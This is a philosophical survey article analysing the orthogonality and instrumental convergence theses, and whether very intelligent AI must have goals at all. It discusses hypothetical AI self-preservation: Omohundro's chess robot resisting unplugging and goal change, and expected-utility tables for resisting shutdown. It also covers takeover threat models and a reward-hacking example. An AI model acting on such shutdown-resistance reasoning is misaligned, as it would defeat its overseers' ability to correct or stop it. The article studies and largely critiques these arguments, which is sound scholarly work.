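# Orthogonality, Instrumental Convergence and the Premise That AI Will Pursue Goals

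## The two theses and the risk argument built on them

The orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis are claims about how an intelligent machine's abilities relate to its goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, including a pointless or destructive one. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, machines with very different goals would tend to seek the same few things, such as survival and resources, as means to those goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave both theses their standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), building the convergence thesis partly on earlier work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Much of the best-known case for catastrophic risk from AI rests on these theses, and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) notes that views on which superintelligent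 AI (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain) threatens human existence often depend on them.

### Agents, goals and rewards

An agent is a system that selects actions because of the outcomes it expects them to bring about. A self-driving car is an agent in this sense if it turns left because it predicts an earlier arrival, but turns right when it learns of a road closure. A pocket calculator is not an agent, because it shows 12 for 7 + 5 regardless of what happens as a result. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an artificial agent in roughly the same way, as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals.

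An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else. If someone buys a train ticket to see the sea, and wants to see the sea for no further reason, buying the ticket is an instrumental goal and seeing the sea is a final goal.

Expected utility is the usual way to make "best achieve" precise. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. The expected utility of an action is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability that the action leads to that outcome:

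EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

A chess player might value a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0. A bold move that wins 60% of the time and otherwise loses has an expected utility of 0.6. A cautious move that wins 30% of the time and otherwise draws has an expected utility of 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, so an agent that maximizes expected utility plays the cautious move. Tarsney stresses that expected utility maximization is an assumption about how an agent chooses means, and that it fits any ranking of outcomes.

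In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward that depends on the results, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that highly rewarded behavior becomes more common. The reward is the designers' stand-in for what they want, and a system can earn it without doing what they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that earned reward for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. A system can also end up aiming at something other than what earned it reward. In another of Thorstad's examples, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and in surroundings full of keys it collected keys and ignored the chests.

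### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom writes that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." In other words, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, each point represents a possible agent. His deliberately odd examples of final goals for a very intelligent machine are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible.

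The case for the orthogonality thesis depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses it to mean something like instrumental rationality, which he glosses as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". With that definition, the thesis is hard to reject. A driver can use the same skill at finding the quickest route to get an ambulance to a hospital or a getaway car out of town, and having more of that skill doesn't change the destination.

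Bostrom has several replies to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would realize that paperclips are not worth devoting a universe to. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, no amount of true belief about what is worthwhile will replace a desire for paperclips. The orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, because an agent might have desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs recommend, or might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at planning. If grasping moral truths takes some further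 faculty, a machine could lack it and still be superintelligent in the sense that matters for predicting what it will do.

This last reply depends heavily on the narrow definition of intelligence. Anyone who thinks intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's ends will find the thesis much less obvious, and may reasonably complain that Bostrom has defined intelligence to exclude the disputed ability.

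He also notes that a very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More important, the thesis is about what is logically possible. It does not establish how likely real machines are to have particular goals, or imply that designers could easily install whichever goal they liked. It does mean that we cannot infer that a system will want good things from the fact that it is very intelligent. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) conclude from this in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that designers who want beneficial goals will have to put them there, because greater intelligence will not supply them.

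### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's convergent means

Bostrom thinks there are at least three ways to predict the behavior of a superintelligent agent, even if it could have almost any final goal. One could know what goal its designers successfully built in, or know that it is a copy of a human mind and has probably inherited human motives. One could also ask what would be useful to the agent whatever its final goal.

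Omohundro had already taken that last approach. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show a common set of "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Goal-seeking systems would model their own operation and improve themselves. They would then make their goals explicit as utility functions and act more and more like the rational agents of economic theory. They would protect their utility functions from alteration and their internal measures of success from corruption. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

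His standard illustration is a robot whose utility function rewards only winning games of chess. The robot can't play chess if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to resist an engineer who wants it to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. More computing power and money would improve its play, and it could get them by breaking into computers or robbing banks. In a later version, Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extended the reasoning to killing the engineer, because "nothing in the simple chess utility function gives a negative weight to murder".

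Some arithmetic shows why the robot's reason to avoid being unplugged does not depend on winning games in particular. Suppose it values each future win at 1 and expects to win 100 games if it keeps running and none if it does not. With a 20% chance of being unplugged, its expected utility is 80. An action that cuts the chance to 5% raises its expected utility to 95, so the robot has reason to take that action unless doing so would lose it more than 15 wins. The result is the same if the robot values paperclips or digits of pi instead of wins, but it changes if the utility function also gives weight to something the action would harm, such as the engineer. Omohundro's own remedy was to build prosocial terms into the utility function and to surround the machines with laws and enforcement.

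Bostrom took over the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. Most people have no drive to fill out a tax return, he points out, yet they do it, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. His instrumental convergence thesis is that there are several instrumental values (instrumental goals, in the terms used here) whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". This is to hold across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". From this he draws a prediction, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He names five:

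- Self-preservation. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by still being around.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged. An agent is more likely to promote its present goals later on if it still has them.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and better information make for better choices of means.
- Technological perfection. More efficient technology gets more of what the agent values out of the same inputs.
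- Resource acquisition. Matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any project, given the technology to use them.

Bostrom says that none of the five is universal. An agent might change its own final goals to make a promise credible to others. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. He also mentions the sea squirt, which fixes itself to a rock and then digests part of its brain. Resources may not be worth acquiring for an agent with poor technology or strong competitors. But even a modest goal does not guarantee that an agent will limit its use of resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck the count, so long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

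Later writers have disputed individual items. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Helena Ward and Jen Semler) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2026) disputes the expectation that AI systems would try to make themselves more capable. The risk argument, however, relies mostly on survival and resources, which are not the items disputed here.

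### The combined argument

At the end of his paper, Bostrom combines the theses to argue that we cannot assume a superintelligence will share humane values, or that a harmless-sounding goal will keep it harmless. Even a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself. He adds in a footnote that human beings might be threats and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* went further, claiming that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe", a line quoted by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who uses decision theory to test the reasoning.

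In steps, the argument is this:

1. Developers will build very intelligent AI.
2. The intelligence of such AI does not guarantee that it has good goals.
3. Agents with most final goals have reason to seek survival and resources.
4. So such AI is likely to seek survival and resources at humanity's expense.

The orthogonality thesis supports step 2 and the instrumental convergence thesis supports step 3, but reaching "at humanity's expense" requires further premises. Tarsney lists two: that it is hard to be confident, before releasing an agent, that training has removed a tendency most agents would have by default, and that a superhuman agent that valued power would be catastrophically dangerous. Thorstad doubts that agents will pursue everything that would be useful to them, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity.

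Even if one grants all of that, the argument has an earlier gap. Step 1 is about very intelligent systems, and intelligence in Bostrom's sense is a skill. Step 3 is that most agents with final goals have reason to seek survival and resources. It applies to the systems in step 1 only if they have final goals, and no step shows that they do. Step 2 cannot show this, since "its intelligence does not guarantee good goals" is as true of a system with no goals as of a system with bad ones.

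A program might take any objective a user types in, write out the best plan for reaching it, and halt. It would be superb at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so step 1 would be true even if developers built nothing else. The four steps don't establish whether such a program would have a final goal of its own or any reason to avoid being switched off.

Published versions of the argument treat agency in different ways. The shortest version comes from two critics, Müller and Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They reconstruct the standard case from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Agency does not appear as a premise. Häggström, who defends the case for risk, accepts in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon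 instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that this reconstruction captures an important part of how many researchers think.

Other writers put agency into the definition of intelligence. In a 2008 talk on his drives (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. A widely used definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which Everitt and colleagues adopt, makes intelligence a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Definitions like Omohundro's close the gap in the argument, but they turn Step 1 into a prediction that developers will build machines that pursue goals. Evidence that machines are getting better at prediction and planning is then not enough to support it.

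The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more explicit about agency, treating it as something to argue for separately from power. His version of the argument, which Thorstad takes as the leading one, begins with the premises that it will become possible and affordable to build "relevantly powerful and agentic AI systems" and that there will be strong incentives to do so. Tarsney, who sees some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, likewise says it is debatable, and not at all obvious, whether a sufficiently capable AI system must be an agent.

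So the argument from the two theses needs a further premise linking intelligence to agency. What would make a system that is very good at finding ways to achieve goals also have a goal of its own and act on it?

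## Neutral between goals, or without any goal

Suppose a program writes out the best plan for any objective a user types in, and then halts. Its planning ability is neutral between goals, because it would serve any objective equally well. The program is also goal-free, because it has no final goal of its own. These two properties are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. A paperclip maximizer's planning ability is neutral between goals, since the same ability would serve a thumbtack maximizer, but the paperclip maximizer is not goal-free. A stone is goal-free but has no abilities.

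Someone who calls intelligence "goal-neutral" may mean that it is compatible with any goal or that it does not include one. The difference matters to the risk argument because a very able system may need to survive to achieve its goal, even an unknown one, but has no reason to survive if it has no goal.

### What the orthogonality thesis needs

The orthogonality thesis requires only that intelligence be an ability that is neutral between goals. Bostrom explains the thesis by noting that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal, and he describes the points on his graph as "intelligent agents of different paired specifications". The thesis is that for nearly every level of intelligence n and nearly every final goal G, there could be an agent with intelligence n and final goal G. This leaves open whether there could also be something with intelligence n and no final goal.

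Bostrom also writes that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, the set may need to be "functionally integrated with the agent's decision-processes", which takes processing power. He gives this as one reason why unintelligent systems might not be able to have every kind of goal, but the requirement applies to highly intelligent systems too. If designers saved the words "make paperclips" in a file that no part of the system ever read, the system would not have that goal, however well it planned. Bostrom also considers a machine so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires. He says it would support his thesis if designers could make it "motivated to pursue any given final goal", so here too he has in mind a system with a goal.

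In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explicitly assumes that an AI has goals. He defines an AI as an artificial algorithm that "demonstrates an ability to achieve goals in varied and general situations". Something could have that ability without having goals, so he adds in a footnote, "We need to assume it has goals, of course." The footnote also gives what he calls an informal test, by which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is one of its goals. The test is too broad as it stands, because a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom without having a goal.

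He then defends a restricted thesis, that "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided the goals are not unmanageably complicated and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. A system without goals is neither an example nor a counterexample, because he has already excluded such systems in the footnote.

Tarsney's recent wording is looser. Tarsney writes that an AI's being very good at means-ends reasoning "doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular ...". The examples given are human welfare, the moral good and an aversion to power, so Tarsney evidently means that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. But the sentence is equally true of a system with no final goals.

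*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence is not even neutral between goals. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in, and the two cannot realistically be separated completely. This seems right about organisms, but it is a weaker objection to a thesis about which agents are possible, since engineers need not build minds the way evolution did. If the argument also applied to machines, it would be a bigger problem for the idea of intelligence without goals than for the paperclip maximizer, which does value something.

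### Armstrong's oracle argument

Goal-free systems fall outside the thesis, but some of the main arguments for it make use of them. One of Armstrong's arguments concerns an oracle, a superintelligent AI that answers questions about the world accurately and does nothing else. Suppose someone believes that no superintelligent agent could have a certain goal G. Armstrong's reply goes like this:

1. Suppose engineers could build an oracle.
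2. They could also build an AI of merely human-level ability with goal G. (Armstrong argues for this separately, partly on the ground that human beings already have an enormous range of goals, which an AI could copy.)
3. They connect the two, and the human-level AI asks the oracle what would happen if it took various actions.
4. It takes whichever action, going by the oracle's answers, best achieves G.
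5. The pair, taken as one system, is a superintelligent agent with goal G.

The goal G could be almost anything, so anyone who denies that superintelligent agents could have almost any goal must also deny that anyone could build an oracle. Armstrong finds that hard to believe, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. Anyone who denies the thesis must hold that only systems with certain goals can have this general skill.

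Suppose the human-level AI must lease one of two factories, and the oracle predicts that factory A would make 10 million paperclips next year and factory B 12 million. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would lease B, and one that wants as few as possible would lease A. The oracle gives both the same predictions, so the difference between the paperclip maximizer and the paperclip minimizer comes entirely from the AI using the oracle.

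For this to work, the oracle must not have a goal that competes with G. If it did, it might bias its forecasts to serve that goal, and the pair would no longer reliably pursue G. The oracle could still have a goal if that goal were only to answer accurately. But an oracle without any goal meets the requirement most simply, and the argument only needs the oracle to predict. Armstrong uses much the same arrangement earlier in the paper, for agents that could exist only in theory. In that case, a supercomputer outside the universe calculates the course of events and advises an obedient agent inside it, and the agent supplies the goal.

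Armstrong also lists what a person must believe in order to deny the thesis. The list includes the claims that nobody could build oracles or general-purpose planners, that nobody could put a superintelligence's planning abilities to another use, and that an AI "will always come to care intrinsically about things in the real world". Armstrong expects readers to find these claims implausible. But anyone who finds the last one implausible thinks that a superintelligence might not care intrinsically about anything in the real world. It might still have goals in a game or another fictional world, which is one of Armstrong's suggestions for controlling it, or it might have no goals.

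Step 5 is probably the weakest. A human-level AI can only ask the oracle about actions it thinks of, and it may never think of the best one. It could ask the oracle to find the best action instead, but then the oracle is planning as well as predicting. This is not a serious problem for Armstrong, who thinks general-purpose planners are possible too, but it means that nearly all of the pair's intelligence has to be in the oracle, which lacks goal G.

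Other defences of the thesis do not rely on such a component. Armstrong also appeals to AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need impossible amounts of computing power and would maximize whatever reward signal its designers chose. AIXI has a goal from the start, so it is not evidence that intelligence can exist without a goal.

### Yudkowsky's factual questions

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligent AI. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, he imagines that aliens offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. He argues that we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. To plan this, we would ask how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces many.

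He calls these "pure is-questions", questions about what is the case that one can answer without deciding what is good or what anyone ought to do. A machine could therefore answer them as well as we could, without being paid or mistakenly believing that paperclips are precious. His weak conclusion from this is that some possible agent wants paperclips and is good at making them. His strong conclusion is that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or incapable of reflecting on itself, because wanting paperclips adds no difficulty beyond finding out how to make them.

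In symbols, let N(π) be the number of paperclips to expect from following policy π. The planner's question is which policy makes that number largest:

π* = argmax N(π)

The answer, π*, is a fact about the world, like the name of the longest river in France. It is the same for a person who seeks it for the aliens' money, a paperclip maximizer that seeks it to get paperclips, and a machine that prints it and stops. Carrying out π* is a separate step from answering the question.

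Yudkowsky suggests thinking of the paperclip maximizer as made entirely of is-questions. When it takes a person apart for their atoms, it isn't disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life, because it never considers value. This explains well why moral argument wouldn't stop it. But a reference book could contain the correct answers to all of those questions without ever making a paperclip. Yudkowsky fills this gap by supposing an agent "whose nature is just to output actions" that lead to many paperclips. That nature is his assumption and does not follow from the answers.

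He also notes that an efficient thinker has to choose which experiments to run and which questions to spend computing power on, and that "this choice seems to invoke some ordering". A paperclip maximizer can rank lines of research by how much they would help it make paperclips. A goal-free machine would have to rank them some other way, most naturally by how much they bear on the question someone has asked it. That might be enough for a forecast about factories, but it is less clear that it would be enough for a problem that takes years of self-directed research. The case for goal-free superintelligence is most open to attack on this point.

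If these arguments work, they seem to establish more than orthogonality. Engineers who could build an oracle and connect a goal to it later would have a superintelligent system that pursued no goal until they connected one. And if it is possible to work out the best way to make paperclips without wanting paperclips, and the same is true of every other goal, it might seem to follow that planning requires no wants at all.

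That last inference is too quick, because a superb planner might have to want something even if no particular want is necessary. Similarly, a person needs food but can do without any particular food. In Yudkowsky's own example, the human planners don't want paperclips, but they do want the money. The oracle is better evidence, because it has to exist on its own before anyone attaches it to anything. Someone who thinks goal-free superintelligence is impossible must either give the oracle a harmless goal, such as accuracy, or defend orthogonality in another way.

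### Hume on belief and action

The idea that facts alone don't settle what to do goes back to David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume sets out to prove that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". He argues that abstract reasoning such as arithmetic affects our actions only by guiding our judgments about causes and effects. A merchant, for example, adds up an account to learn what sum will pay a debt. Reasoning about causes and effects tells us how to get or avoid things, but we would never care that one thing causes another if we were indifferent to both. The prospect of pleasure or pain makes us want or avoid something, and this impulse "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it". In a later discussion of the passions, Hume says that matters of fact that excite neither desire nor aversion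 are "totally indifferent" and cannot be a motive to any action.

On the resulting view, which philosophers call Humean, belief alone does not move anyone to act; a desire must also be present. Hume himself may not have held this view in its modern form. *Hume and the Debate on ‘Motivating Reasons’* calls the claim that belief is inert "the official Humean line", but concludes that Hume does not fit into the modern debates about motivation that it discusses.

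Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis using the Humean view that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act. If this view is right, a machine with perfect beliefs about causes and effects but no desires would do nothing. It might know that leasing factory B leads to more paperclips, and that it will make no more forecasts if someone unplugs it, but it would not act on either fact. More intelligence would give it more true beliefs, which would not move it to act either.

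The intelligent beings we know always pursue goals, but their example may not show that intelligence produces action by itself. Hume argued that some desires, such as benevolence, kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. If he is right, intelligent people act as they do partly because of desires that hardly anyone notices. A machine that tried to stay in existence would need something like the love of life, or some other goal that its survival served.

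One can reject the Humean view and hold that some beliefs motivate whoever has them. Intelligence could then produce motivation without any prior desire. But it would be awkward for the risk argument to rely on this, because the usual candidates are beliefs about what is good, and a machine that acted on true beliefs about what is good would presumably not turn people into paperclips.

### Whether "no goal" is a point on the goal axis

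If the goal axis of Bostrom's graph contains only final goals, a goal-free superintelligence has no place on the graph, even if one is possible, just as a person without a job doesn't appear in a list of workers sorted by employer. On this interpretation, the orthogonality thesis leaves open whether such a system is possible.

One could try to make room for it with a utility function that gives every outcome the same number, c. The expected utility of any action would then be

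EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × c = c

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every action is as good as every other, and the agent has no more reason to keep itself running than to let someone switch it off. It does have a utility function, so one could give it a point on the graph. The orthogonality thesis would then imply that it could be superintelligent, unless it is one of the exceptions that Bostrom's "more or less any" allows for.

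An indifferent agent differs from an oracle because it compares outcomes and finds them tied, while an oracle doesn't choose its answers by comparing their consequences. Leaving goal-free systems off the graph also seems closer to Bostrom's text, since he says the points represent agents. On either interpretation, the thesis gives no reason to expect that a very intelligent machine will have a goal.

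### A measure of intelligence that counts only performance

Some definitions of intelligence leave much less room for a goal-free superintelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took from psychologists' definitions the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

π is the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick an action given everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, such as a game, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit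 halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. Since nobody can compute K exactly, the formula defines intelligence but isn't a practical test of it.

In a toy version of the measure, two environments have complexities of 3 and 5 bits, and so weights of 1/8 and 1/32. A system that earns 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second scores 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125. Another system understands both environments equally well but takes no interest in the rewards, and earns 0.1 in each by luck. It scores about 0.0156, roughly a seventh as much, because the formula has no term for what a system knows or could do if it tried.

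The kind of intelligence that interests Legg and Hutter requires an objective that the agent actively pursues. They grant that an agent without a goal might still be intelligent in some abstract way, but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and, more importantly, "of no practical consequence". They expect an agent that acts at random to score lower than any other, except agents that are trying to do badly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would also score very low, because it can only play chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher.

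*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in decision making but rejects using simplicity to justify the weights. Changing the weights would not help the uninterested system much, though, because it would still rely on luck in every environment.

In a later version of the measure, an agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) lets environments punish as well as reward, on a scale from −1 to 1. It gives each environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments trade places. Whatever an agent that ignores rewards gains by luck in one environment, it loses in the mirror image. This applies both to a machine that always presses the same button and to one that could out-plan any human being but ignores rewards.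 *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats this result as reasonable to expect of an intelligence measure.

An agent that works to avoid reward gets a negative score. Alexander and Hutter consider dropping the minus sign, which they say would fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis better. Getting every question wrong on a true-false test is as hard as getting every question right, and may be deliberate. Dropping the sign gives full credit to an agent with a perverse goal, but it makes no difference to an agent with no goal, whose score is still 0. It also doesn't help Bostrom's sand-counting machine if it keeps counting regardless of the rewards. So the measure is neutral about what an environment rewards, but it assumes that an intelligent agent will pursue the reward.

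If future AI scores very highly on Legg and Hutter's measure, it will therefore behave as if it were pursuing a goal. Being extremely good at planning does not imply this, and some critics say the risk argument shifts from one sense of "intelligence" to another.

### A chess engine, an oracle and an idle superintelligence

A chess engine's ability is neutral between goals only within chess. If a programmer reverses the numbers that the engine assigns to positions, the same search will look for the quickest way to lose, but it still won't help anyone run a factory. It is harder to say whether the engine has a goal. It passes Armstrong's ice cream test, since it steers toward checkmate from many different positions and changes its plan when the opponent does something unexpected. But it steers only the position on the board. Omohundro's chess robot had the goal of winning games in the outside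 world, which gave it a reason to stop people from unplugging it. An ordinary engine has no such reason, because its calculations don't include being unplugged. Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry, and the same question could be asked about guarding its power supply.

An oracle's ability is much closer to neutral between goals, because people can ask it about anything. In a way it also passes the ice cream test, since it reaches an accurate answer whatever question it starts from. That looks like another fault in the test. To find out whether the oracle is pursuing accuracy, someone would have to obstruct it, for instance by cutting off half its data. A system pursuing accuracy might look for another source of data or steer people toward easier questions. A strict oracle would give the best answer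 it could from the remaining data. Its score on Alexander and Hutter's measure is 0 as long as rewards make no difference to its answers, because every environment that rewards true answers has an equally weighted counterpart that punishes them.

An idle superintelligence, which could out-plan everyone but never does anything, seems to be the clearest case of a goal-free system, but Legg and Hutter's point about unobservable intelligence applies to it. We say that a sleeping grandmaster can play chess because she would play well if someone woke her and gave her a board. If nothing would get the idle system to produce a plan, it is hard to see what could make it true that it can. So the idea makes sense only if something would bring the ability out, such as a question or a goal that someone gives the system. In that case, an idle superintelligence is much like an oracle that nobody has asked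 anything.

A system might also be idle because idleness is its goal. A superintelligent agent whose only final goal is that its output stays blank forever might be indistinguishable from the goal-free system even after years of observation. But if engineers tried to give either one a new goal, only the agent with the blank-output goal would have a reason to stop them.

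## What instrumental convergence assumes about the agent

An agent can have a reason to stop its engineers and still let them go ahead. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis uses the word "implying" to connect a claim about what would be useful to a prediction about what agents will do.

Thorstad separates these two claims and adds a stronger one:

- **Goal Realization.** Several things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
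- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

His example is money, which would help him with many of his goals. He does pursue it, at least to the extent of hoping for a salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity, and he thinks this is partly because most people don't find it appealing, not only because they would expect to fail.

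The risk argument requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but Thorstad points out that many later versions of the thesis contain only Goal Realization. He quotes Adam Bales and colleagues, who define the thesis as the claim that certain subgoals, such as resisting shutdown, are useful for achieving a wide variety of final goals. That claim could be true even if nobody ever built a machine that pursued goals.

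### From a useful means to an action

Suppose that staying switched on would help a system to finish a task. Before we can predict that it will try to stay on, at least five other things must be true:

1. The system has a final goal.
2. The goal reaches into the future. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation begins with an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future", because only such an agent gains anything by still being around later.
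3. The system recognizes that staying on would help.
4. It acts on what it recognizes. A person can want to be healthier, know that exercise would help, and stay on the sofa.
5. It has no competing goal that outweighs the benefit of staying on.

An outcome-directed goal is a goal about how the world turns out later, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Answering the present question politely is not an outcome-directed goal.

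Bostrom thinks convergent instrumental reasons predict behavior better the more intelligent an agent is, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize its true instrumental reasons and so to act in ways that serve its goals. This is a good argument that an intelligent system will recognize useful means, but it doesn't show that the system has a goal, that the goal is outcome-directed, or that nothing outweighs that goal. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a very intelligent agent could care only about the next five seconds, or care more about obeying its engineers than about anything else.

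### One task and four systems

Suppose a task will succeed with probability 0.9 if a system stays on, and with probability 0.1 if someone switches it off and a cruder backup takes over. An agent that values the task gives success a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. For now, suppose also that resisting shutdown always works.

| System | Expected utility of resisting | Expected utility of allowing shutdown | Behavior |
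|---|---|---|---|
| Values only success | 0.9 | 0.1 | Resists |
| Values success but puts a cost c on resisting | 0.9 − c | 0.1 | Resists only if c is below 0.8 |
| Cares only about the present step | Same as allowing | Same as resisting | Has no reason to resist |
| Predicts and does nothing else | None | None | Reports 0.9 and 0.1 |

Staying on raises the chance of success by 0.8 in every row, but only the agent that values nothing except success is sure to resist being switched off.

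The agent's aversion to resisting, c, might come from respect for the engineers or just a dislike of effort. Whether it is large enough to prevent resistance depends on how much the agent values success. If success is worth 10 instead of 1, resisting gains the agent 8, and an aversion of 5 will no longer stop it. So an agent that is averse to resisting may still resist shutdown.

The agent that cares only about the present step has no preference between resisting and allowing, as long as both leave that step equally well done. It might still resist by chance, but the 0.8 doesn't affect its choice, and a more accurate estimate wouldn't change that.

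The predictor may have a more accurate model of the situation than any of the others. It could have calculated both probabilities to ten decimal places and found the best way to stop someone from reaching the switch. It doesn't use this information, because it doesn't have the goal of making the task succeed. A person who reads the report and blocks the switch would be the agent.

### Whether the attempt is worth making

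In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow disputes the inference in Bostrom's thesis even for systems that have goals. He distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway.

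The four-system example hid this problem by supposing that resistance always works. Suppose instead that it works with probability q, and that if it fails, the annoyed engineers cancel the task, so that it has no chance of success. For an agent that values only success,

EU(resist) = 0.9q

EU(allow) = 0.1

The agent should resist only if q, the chance that resisting works, is greater than 1/9. If that chance is 10%, even an agent that cares only about the task should let the engineers switch it off. To have a reason to resist, an agent therefore has to expect that trying to stay on would help with the task, and not just that staying on would help.

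One reply is that a superintelligent agent would find it much easier than we do to get resources or avoid shutdown. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that its costs are low means assuming something about its desires, which anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should be wary of doing. This answer works well for costs such as effort and lost time, but less well for the chance of success, q, which depends on what the agent can do. Someone can think a superintelligence's q would be close to 1 without projecting human desires onto it.

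Bostrom has a similar reply about resources. With mature technology, an agent could begin colonizing the universe by building a single self-reproducing probe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the extra matter to build defenses, or computers to work out better plans for the planet. Bostrom makes exceptions for agents with poor technology or strong rivals, so as an agent becomes more powerful, there are probably fewer things that would be useful to it but not worth pursuing, though whether everything useful becomes worth pursuing depends on what else the agent wants.

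### A moderate amount of resources or an extreme amount

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. A natural answer is that the action makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this requires a baseline for comparison. The baseline can't be the chance of success if the agent does nothing. Suppose an applicant will get a job only by doing nothing. Doing nothing is then the only way to promote the applicant's goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

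Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative, which makes some alarming claims much less alarming. For example, cooking and eating people would promote almost any goal a man called Brett might have, if the alternative were cooking and eating poison. That is no reason to fear Brett unless he is likely to face that choice.

Acquiring extreme amounts of resources rather than none would promote almost any goal. But agents will rarely have only those two options, and Sharadin suggests that we could guarantee them a moderate amount through something like a basic income. He rejects the more frightening claim that acquiring extreme rather than moderate amounts would promote almost any goal. If someone wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, a million dollars is no more useful than one dollar.

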